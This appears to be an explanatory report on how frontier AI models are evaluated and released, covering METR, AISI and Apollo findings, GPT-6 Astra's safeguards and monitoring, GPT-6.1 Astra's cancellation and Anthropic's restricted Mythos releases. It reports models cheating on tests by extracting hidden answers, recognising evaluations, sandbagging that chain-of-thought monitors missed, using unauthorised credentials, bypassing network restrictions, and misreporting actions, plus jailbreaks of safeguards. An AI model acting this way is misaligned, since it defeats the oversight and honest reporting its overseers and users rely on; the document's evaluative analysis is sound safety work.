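Even with good tools, a model may not try its best. It could hold back if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Forkast reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in 16% of samples. The figure for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint was 43%. Testers can count only what the model writes down, so the lower figure could mean that the newer model recognised fewer tests,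 or that it recognised just as many and mentioned it less often.

Apollo was testing behaviour, and its figures don't show that either model concealed an ability. But METR (2026) also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. Evaluators can detect some deliberate failures by reading a model's written reasoning. They can also give the model extra training that rewards success on the task, since a model that was holding back may improve suspiciously fast. Few outside evaluators have the access or time for this extra training.

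### The version that goes out

After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI's first results had indicated that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower. This was no longer true, although the model's name hadn't changed. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what frontier models can do.

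Outside testers have continued to face the mismatch that ARC faced with GPT-4, between the version they test and the version released. In February 2025, METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's AI-assisted compilation of quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI had broken them, and AISI couldn't verify that the final configuration worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

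A developer could freeze the model before testing begins, but this delays the launch, and fixing any problem the tests find creates a new, untested version. A faster option is to run the slow tests on an earlier checkpoint and repeat the quick ones on the final version. This works if the quick tests would detect the improvements that matter. A multiple-choice biology exam, for instance, might miss a large gain in the model's ability to plan experiments.

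OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Starting earlier gives testers more time to design experiments, but the model is still changing during that time, so someone still has to check the final version.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that developers file a hash with an auditor to keep track of model versions. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, the numbers adjusted during training. If the hash of the model in use matches the one on file, the auditor knows that the two models are identical.

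### How many failures are enough

Suppose a model has a true chance p of succeeding at a task on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that would still produce such a run of failures 5% of the time is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails a task in all ten attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 26%. If it fails in all of a hundred attempts, the bound is about 3%.

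Low success rates matter because an attacker can often try again. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. But a tester who ran the same model ten times would see only failures about 60% of the time. The table gives the bound for longer runs of failures and what it implies for an attacker with 100 attempts.

| Test runs, all failures | Highest success rate not excluded | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
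|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

To be reasonably sure that an attacker will fail, a tester needs about 58 failed runs for each attempt the attacker might make. For 100 attempts, that comes to 5,841 runs, which is too many to carry out before every launch if each run is a 20-hour network attack.

The calculation is often too pessimistic, because real attempts aren't independent. METR found that on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, a system built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model lacks a skill that a task requires, its hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than its first. A tester limited to 100 runs may learn more from running 20 different tasks five times each than from running one task 100 times.

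Not every attacker can keep trying, because a failed intrusion may alert the defenders and a failed laboratory experiment uses up weeks and materials. Evaluators should base the number of test runs on the threat model, with many more runs for an attack that someone can repeat easily and unnoticed.

Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, as AISI's results for Mythos Preview show. The first checkpoint completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) of 7% to 65%. The later checkpoint completed it in six of ten, which gives 26% to 88%. If the two checkpoints were equally able, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 37% of the time, based on a standard test for small samples. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that the later checkpoint was better,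 though its success on Cooling Tower points the same way. Ten runs can easily show that a model has a dangerous ability, as the first checkpoint's three successes did for this attack, but they can hardly ever rule one out.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

More runs don't help if testers can't agree on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In some attempts, the model made intermediate submissions with hidden code that would reveal information about the task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

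METR usually marks cheating attempts as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper bound is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide partly because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

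The most relevant figure depends on the threat model. If the worry is that AI will automate research, a model that steals the answer to an exercise hasn't shown that it can work the answer out, so it makes sense to score the run as a failure. If the worry is hacking, a model that breaks into the part of the system where the answers are kept has shown some of the ability being tested. Testers should decide which figure to use before the runs begin.

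METR considered none of the three values a robust measurement, but it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement because the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That conclusion was probably right, but METR's own measurement did little to support it. Arguing from the trend is also least reliable when a model breaks it, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did on AISI's cybersecurity tasks.

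Detecting cheating in test runs takes labour. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, looks for more by hand, and then has several people review what it finds. Using AI graders alone would be quicker, but they also make mistakes. Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that such graders may overlook harmful content or favour long answers and models from their own developer, Business Standard reports.

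### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For biological weapons, the question is usually whether a model helps a person succeed at physical work, and the most direct test is to compare people who have the model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks from 26 June 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. In one group, 77 participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual misuse filters. The other 76 could use only the internet.

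The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of those without it (6.6%).

The trial was too small to show that the models didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

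Other measures leaned towards a benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step.

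Nobody has set the number that would determine whether 1.4 times is alarming. OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to "meaningful" assistance to novices, and a company could interpret this result as meeting that threshold or falling short of it.

The results also depend on how well the participants used the models. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Participants also struggled to get correct DNA sequences from the models. If the threat is an untrained person acting alone, these difficulties are part of a realistic test. But a determined group would practise and might build better tools. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

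The researchers published the trial's results on 18 February 2026, almost six months after it ended. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had been released partway through it. By publication, Anthropic alone had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A developer can't wait eight months for a trial of each new model, so it has to rely on quicker tests, mostly written ones. The trial is still useful for judging those tests. Models that beat experts on written biology questions gave novices at most a modest advantage at the bench, so a high written score is weak evidence of danger. A low score would be more reassuring if the test has overestimated practical help in the past.

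### Disputes over testing time

Outsiders have argued about testing time more than any other requirement, perhaps because days are easy to count. In 2024, testers completed the evaluations of GPT-4o under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in a single week despite complaints from employees, according to a report carried by the Sun Journal. A member of the company's preparedness team admitted that the timing had been "squeezed", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. OpenAI's system card for the model describes a longer process, in which more than 100 outside testers had access to various versions from early March to late June. The two accounts can both be true because the card covers a different kind of testing. The model launched on 13 May, so more than a month of the outside testing took place after its release.

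The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers only days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts came from eight OpenAI staff and outside testers, and that some of GPT-4's concerning abilities had emerged only after two months of testing. Some evaluators had longer than days; METR worked on o3, one of the models in dispute, and its sibling o4-mini for about three weeks by its own account, or 15 days according to OpenAI.

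Outside testing was often still short in 2026. According to miclchen, AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days in September. OpenAI said that it had itself spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and strengthening it against attack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

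These figures cover only tests whose length was disclosed, so they may not be typical. Still, they are well short of the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers an appropriate minimum for most evaluations of the gravest risks. METR needs at least one to two weeks just to measure a time horizon, so AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 would not have been enough for that. annawang would set a legal minimum of 10 days for each checkpoint, and perhaps raise it to 90, because some problems take time to appear, such as those that arise when many copies of a model work together.

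A minimum period would stop the most hurried launches. But testers could still spend 90 days running a saturated test on the wrong checkpoint.

### When the answer stays open

Sometimes a tester does all of this as well as anyone could and still can't tell whether the model has the ability. The tester can still estimate a range and ask whether its upper end would be dangerous. In November 2025, METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, between 75 and 350 minutes. It judged the model a small, low-risk step beyond GPT-5, which it had already examined. If automating AI research requires projects that last weeks, even 350 minutes is far too short, so the exact value doesn't matter. This method fails when the upper end is high enough to be dangerous, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol.

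Testers can also look for a specific weakness that would keep the model from enabling the harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 argues that the model falls short of CB-2, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, partly because it had not improved on several faults that the company considered disqualifying in an earlier model. A known fault can be more convincing than a long list of failed runs, since it explains why those runs failed and why more would fail. Someone then has to check that a user couldn't get around the fault with another tool or a human helper, and repeat the check for the next version.

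If tests on set tasks stop being informative, evaluators can study what the model does in practice. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, which no set task can measure directly. The card for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, reported that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks before release, but called its work preliminary and said it was not meant to verify any threshold.

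METR was meanwhile conducting an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, with access to unreleased models and interviews with staff. It found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The interval includes both a doubling and a rise of only 60%. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Five days after the report came out, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold.

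Such an investigation can answer questions that a test can't, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

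Better measurements may come too late for the model being evaluated, because researchers are still working on them. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, for example, suggests having AI models estimate how hard a task is instead of timing an expert on it, once the models' estimates have been checked against known cases.

Until then, the developer can apply the safeguards as though the model had the ability, and the tester can decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received its first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

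## When safeguards and behaviour are good enough for release

Once a developer treats a model as dangerous, the release decision depends on residual risk, the danger that remains with every safeguard switched on. This risk is never zero, because a model that can find security flaws for a defender will sometimes find them for an attacker who convincingly poses as one, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

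### What "sufficiently minimize" can mean

OpenAI's condition for releasing a dangerous model is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This could mean that the risk is below an absolute limit, that the model adds little risk beyond what existing tools already pose, or that its benefits outweigh the harm. The same model can meet the condition under one reading and fail it under another.

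Suppose a company estimates a 50 in 10,000 chance that someone will use its new model in a severe cyberattack within a year. In 45 of those 50 cases, the attackers would have succeeded anyway with tools they already have. Security teams using the model would also prevent other severe attacks, which would have a 20 in 10,000 chance of happening without it.

If the company has set an absolute limit of 10 in 10,000, the model fails by a wide margin. If the same limit applies to added risk, the model passes, because it adds only 5 in 10,000. If the company weighs harm against benefit, the model passes easily, because it prevents four times as much risk as it adds. But if security teams are slow to install fixes and prevent only 2 in 10,000, the release makes severe attacks more likely overall, and the model fails the harm-benefit test even though it still passes on added risk.

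An absolute limit is hard to apply because nobody has a record of AI-assisted catastrophes to estimate the odds from. Added risk is easier to argue about, but it lets danger build up. Ten companies could each release a model that adds a risk of 5 in 10,000, and every model would pass even though together they added 50 in 10,000. Weighing benefits makes sense for tools that defenders need, but the company that does the weighing also earns revenue from the release, and the harm may fall on people who don't benefit.

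OpenAI uses two of these readings in its account of GPT-6 Astra, without choosing between them or setting a numerical threshold. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes assessing whether the model reduces the skill, time or cost that a serious attack requires, which is a question about added risk. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September also called helping defenders "a central pillar of our safety approach", which is an argument from benefit.

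### A safety case for misuse

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write them for regulators. An AI developer would state a claim and the setting where it applies, give the argument with evidence for each step, and list the known gaps.

The developer of a hypothetical coding model that can write attacks on company networks claims that no criminal without expert skills will get a working attack from it in the first six months after release. The claim covers only the ordinary paid product with every safeguard on. A thief who steals the model's weights and a security firm that has the model with looser filters fall outside the claim, and those situations need their own safety cases.

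The argument is that the criminal would need about ten forbidden answers, one for each stage of the attack, and would have to get each one past two barriers. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, and a separate filter checks whatever the model writes. The developer also closes any account after 20 blocked attempts.

The developer hired testers, who used the best tricks they could find and got past the refusals in 10% of attempts. The filter missed 10% of a sample of harmful answers. If the two barriers fail independently, 1% of attempts succeed. A criminal would then get about one answer from every five accounts and need about 50 accounts to collect all ten. The developer's checks on payment cards and phone numbers would probably catch someone using that many accounts.

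The largest gap is the assumption that the model and the filter fail independently. A trick that disguises a harmful request as homework may get past both. In the worst case, the filter misses everything that gets past the model, so 10% of attempts succeed and five accounts are enough. The claim is then hard to believe, even though neither test score has changed. A critic can object without questioning the developer's good faith, by asking the testers to attack both barriers together.

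Even with that test, someone may discover a trick after launch that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. A good safety case therefore also states which findings would make the developer withdraw the model.

### GPT-6 Astra from warning to release

OpenAI began releasing Astra less than four weeks after warning, on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that this assessment was preliminary. OpenAI nevertheless paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. Work that met the rules continued, with monitors reading the model's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent.

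The evidence for the Critical designation on 1 September included Astra's attempt to break into a widely used browser. Experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, the kind OpenAI's threshold concerns, so the designation rests more on OpenAI's own trials than on Irregular's.

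In the same announcement, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. It also said it was still running a new wave of attacks on those safeguards, so it announced its conclusion before this testing was finished. On 3 September it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, with all paying subscribers to follow "in the coming days", according to The Stack.

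### Astra's safeguards against misuse

OpenAI planned for the risk that a malicious user might direct the model to cause a disaster, or that the model might cause one by taking an action nobody had authorised.

OpenAI combined several barriers against malicious users. It trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests. In higher-risk uses, software monitors the model's internal activity and pauses an answer that seems about to turn harmful, while a second check determines whether to block it. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking and passes them to a slower model, which blocks dangerous answers. If an account looks risky, OpenAI can make Astra refuse a wider range of requests or ban the user. For biology, the company says it trains the refusals separately from the classifiers so that the same trick is less likely to defeat both.

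Astra refused 91.5% of hacking prompts designed to get round refusals, and Sol refused 59%. The comparison favours Astra because automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes the high score more convincing.

Four private testing firms, which had more information about the safeguards than customers get, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks in its own searches that got the model to help write attacks, and it added protections against them.

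In SecureBio's tests, stronger protection came with less help on harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also failed to help with 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Astra still gave some kind of answer to about one in six dangerous requests, though such answers can vary widely in how much they would help an attacker.

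OpenAI reserved GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity uses for a small group of testers. Vetted defenders would get access later through Daybreak, its programme for security professionals. At launch, other users could ask Astra to review code for flaws but not to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit, and the version for vetted defenders completed 92%. Evidence that the standard version is safe to release to the public is therefore only weak evidence that the defenders' version would be.

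### Astra's own behaviour

OpenAI relies first on alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as people intend, to prevent harm that no user asked for. It compared Astra with Sol in its own tests.

| What OpenAI looked for | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% of runs | None |
| Attempts to work around a warning or barrier | 64% of runs | 19% of runs |
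| Attacks on an off-limits system planted as bait | 55.4% of runs | None |
| Unintended harm in simulated office work, with default instructions | 8.0% of runs | 3.0% of runs |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

Astra did better on every measure. OpenAI built the first two tests after training had finished, so Astra could not have been trained on them. Most of the tests are designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't measure failure rates in ordinary use.

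The coding simulation comes closer to ordinary use because it replays tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Astra's 34 flags amount to one in about 1,600 tasks. In one case, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it read workplace messages with a credential it had no permission to use. If the same rate held among customers, a million tasks would produce about 630 such flags. OpenAI cautions that customers' tasks differ from its staff's, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

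Tests by outsiders were less reassuring. AISI found that Astra, without its usual safeguards, completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Apollo Research, which had only three days for testing, saw little deception or sabotage, but Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

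### What OpenAI conceded about monitoring

OpenAI also monitors the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before and between actions. This can expose a harmful plan before the model carries it out, or show that a suspicious action was an honest mistake. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary it published on release day, acknowledged that this monitoring worked less well for Astra than for Sol.

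Astra tends to write less reasoning than Sol and often leaves out the evidence that a monitor needs. It also has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Researchers gave both models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%.

OpenAI then told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the models' reasoning detected nearly all of the questions Sol had got wrong on purpose, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI admitted that if Astra tried this without being told to, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

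OpenAI treats Astra as below its Critical threshold for biology and its High threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because the model scored too low on the relevant tests. A low score is weaker evidence if the model could have failed on purpose without anyone noticing. The experiment shows only that Astra can do this when told to. But according to Transformer, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that it was already holding back on safety tasks it doesn't like.

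The halving of serious flags in the coding simulation is also weaker evidence of better behaviour than it looks. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so a model that writes less incriminating reasoning could get fewer flags without behaving any better. For this to explain the whole drop, the monitor would have to miss more than half of the misbehaviour in Astra that it would have caught in Sol. That is unlikely, because monitors can spot the most destructive actions without seeing the reasoning, but less incriminating reasoning could explain part of the drop.

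Monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning did much better. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack the planted bait, these monitors detected every successful attack. When tuned to catch as much as possible, they also caught nearly all attempts to sabotage a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems. The monitoring system OpenAI actually uses was less reliable, and Astra sometimes kept it from raising the most urgent kind of alert. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in innocent-looking text, so harmful tasks that need long reasoning should still leave a trace.

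OpenAI extended this combined monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, and accepted a 20% increase in computing costs for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. The monitor runs alongside the model and doesn't approve each action in advance, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some requests that come through other companies' software, it can send an alert but can't automatically pause the task.

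OpenAI justifies releasing Astra despite all this by arguing that alignment provides the main protection and monitoring a second layer. The argument is coherent, but it relies heavily on alignment tests that Astra often recognised as tests. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it doesn't give the limit. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, wants developers to agree on shared limits "to avoid races to the bottom", The Stack reports.

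### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report.

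GPT-6.1 Astra was also worse at staying within the limits of what the user had allowed it to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when that could be unsafe. But it had also become less likely to stop before finishing a job. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making an agent persistent and keeping it within its limits.

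Suppose a user asks an agent to book a meeting room, but the booking system has locked her out. A good agent would explain the problem and ask what to do. An agent with the faults that OpenAI described might log in through a colleague's account and report only that the room is booked, leaving the user no reason to check how it happened. Dishonest reporting makes overstepping more dangerous because it hides mistakes that the user might otherwise correct.

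OpenAI had disclosed three days before the cancellation that an agent in training had bypassed its network restrictions. That agent ran on a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI planned to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse and to keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6.

### Pass mark or judgement

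Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and honesty. The remarks Rai quotes don't include the model's scores or the level it had to reach.

OpenAI uses numerical thresholds to judge capabilities. On one virology test, for example, it treats a score of 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves, as a sign that a model may have High capability. But for Astra's refusals, unauthorised actions and monitoring, the system card reports results without pass marks. It reports that Astra attempted to work around 19% of barriers and Sol 64%, but not what rate would have stopped the release.

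OpenAI may have had an unpublished pass mark for GPT-6.1 Astra. It may also have required each new model to be at least as honest and as respectful of limits as the last, which would fit Jain's account. It can't have forbidden every regression, because it released Astra knowing that its reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. The two decisions are consistent if OpenAI puts alignment ahead of monitoring, because it could then justify Astra's weaker monitoring by its better behaviour, an argument it couldn't make for a successor that behaved worse. The public evidence suggests that OpenAI made a judgement, probably a sound one, but outsiders can't check it without the scores.

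It is also unclear whether OpenAI's framework required the cancellation. None of the framework's capability thresholds measures honesty or obedience. Poor alignment could still make the safeguards insufficient for a model with Critical hacking skills, because OpenAI counts harm the model causes on its own initiative. Jain spoke more generally of a high bar for models released to users, which may be a separate product standard the company can change more easily.

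If a pass mark is published, engineers could train the model to do well on that particular test, a problem Fazl Barez raised with the Science Media Centre. To reduce this risk, a developer could set the pass mark before training and have someone write new test tasks afterwards. The second step is feasible, since OpenAI already writes some of its alignment tests after training.

Andrea Baronchelli thought OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would defend selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But carmakers have to meet braking standards that they didn't write, and AI companies have no equivalent. He noted that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm, and that testing one agent alone can't always predict how a group of them will behave. Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI for health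 at the University of Sheffield, welcomed the decision as "one small step" and called for enforceable rules led by governments. He was sceptical of companies' talk of slowing down, saying that the more of it he hears, the less change he sees.

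## Releasing a model to some users and withholding it from others

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from all its customers. A developer can also release a dangerous model only to selected users, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking features. This restricted access makes the most sense when the same ability lets some people prevent a harm and others cause it.

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. The developer first gives access to 30 companies that write such software, after checking that each one does the work it claims and keeps its accounts secure. Their contracts let them examine only their own products, and the developer monitors their requests. Other customers will get the model once the developer has built a filter against attacks on hospitals and outside testers have tried for a month to get round it without success.

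That last condition makes the arrangement a gate. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) reports that Google announced the model on 30 September 2026 with restricted initial access. This restriction was a gate only if a bad safety finding could have kept it in place.

Admitting more vetted users is also a safety decision. If each vetted company has an independent 1% chance per year of letting a criminal into its account, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year is about 26% with 30 companies and 87% with 200.

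### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but said it would not release the model to the public. In tests, the model had found and exploited zero-day flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic concluded that broad access would help attackers as well as defenders.

In *Claude Mythos*, the critic thezvi contrasts the decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release with OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2, which came from a general worry about what easily produced text might do. Thezvi considers the danger from Mythos Preview specific, because a general release would have let anyone with a credit card obtain working attacks on nearly all the world's software.

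Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to hold the model back. Anthropic assessed four dangers under the policy, none of them cyberattack, and judged the catastrophic risk from all four to be low. Someone who knew only the policy could not have predicted the decision. It is good that Anthropic was more careful than its rules required, but the company could have dropped this precaution without breaking them.

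Anthropic instead gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, and more than 40 other organisations got access. The terms of access allowed only defensive cybersecurity work. Software monitored members' use for signs of misuse but did not block their exchanges with the model, according to a separate document titled *Project Glasswing*, which summarises the system card.

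Anthropic and outside groups, including government bodies, tested the model for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had trained, but reported that in rare cases it took clearly forbidden actions. The company also admitted that, late in its evaluations, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. Such mistakes matter less when only about 50 organisations have the model.

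Anthropic planned to use these findings to guide the release of future models and the design of their safeguards. It did not specify a result that would lead it to release Mythos Preview itself to the public.

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare that the first group had barely covered. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company chose these organisations because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

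### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic ended the wait for a public model on 9 June, when it launched two versions of a newer one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says both use the same underlying model. A spokesperson told Semafor, in *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*, that the difference was "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow". Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of Glasswing partners.

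Fable 5 relied heavily on misuse classifiers. If one detected a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets the model to help with a wide range of forbidden requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

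A week before the launch, Anthropic had said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built, and that the hard part was making them both strong and precise. Fable 5 largely avoided the need for precision by blocking many harmless requests along with the dangerous ones. The launch is easier to reconcile with the earlier statement if Anthropic had since decided that it could do without precision, but it did not explain what had changed.

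Anthropic has kept the two versions since. Fable 5.2 is open to the public, and vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. On one test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so Fable's stricter safeguards made little difference for ordinary scientists on that test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also reports that Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, did better than the restricted Mythos 5.1 on two cybersecurity tests. Abilities that had seemed limited to a special class of model had reached Anthropic's regular models, so the company now had to control access to the version of each model without safeguards.

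### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an export control, a legal restriction on giving sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic received it on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

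The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government's letter did not explain the concern in detail.

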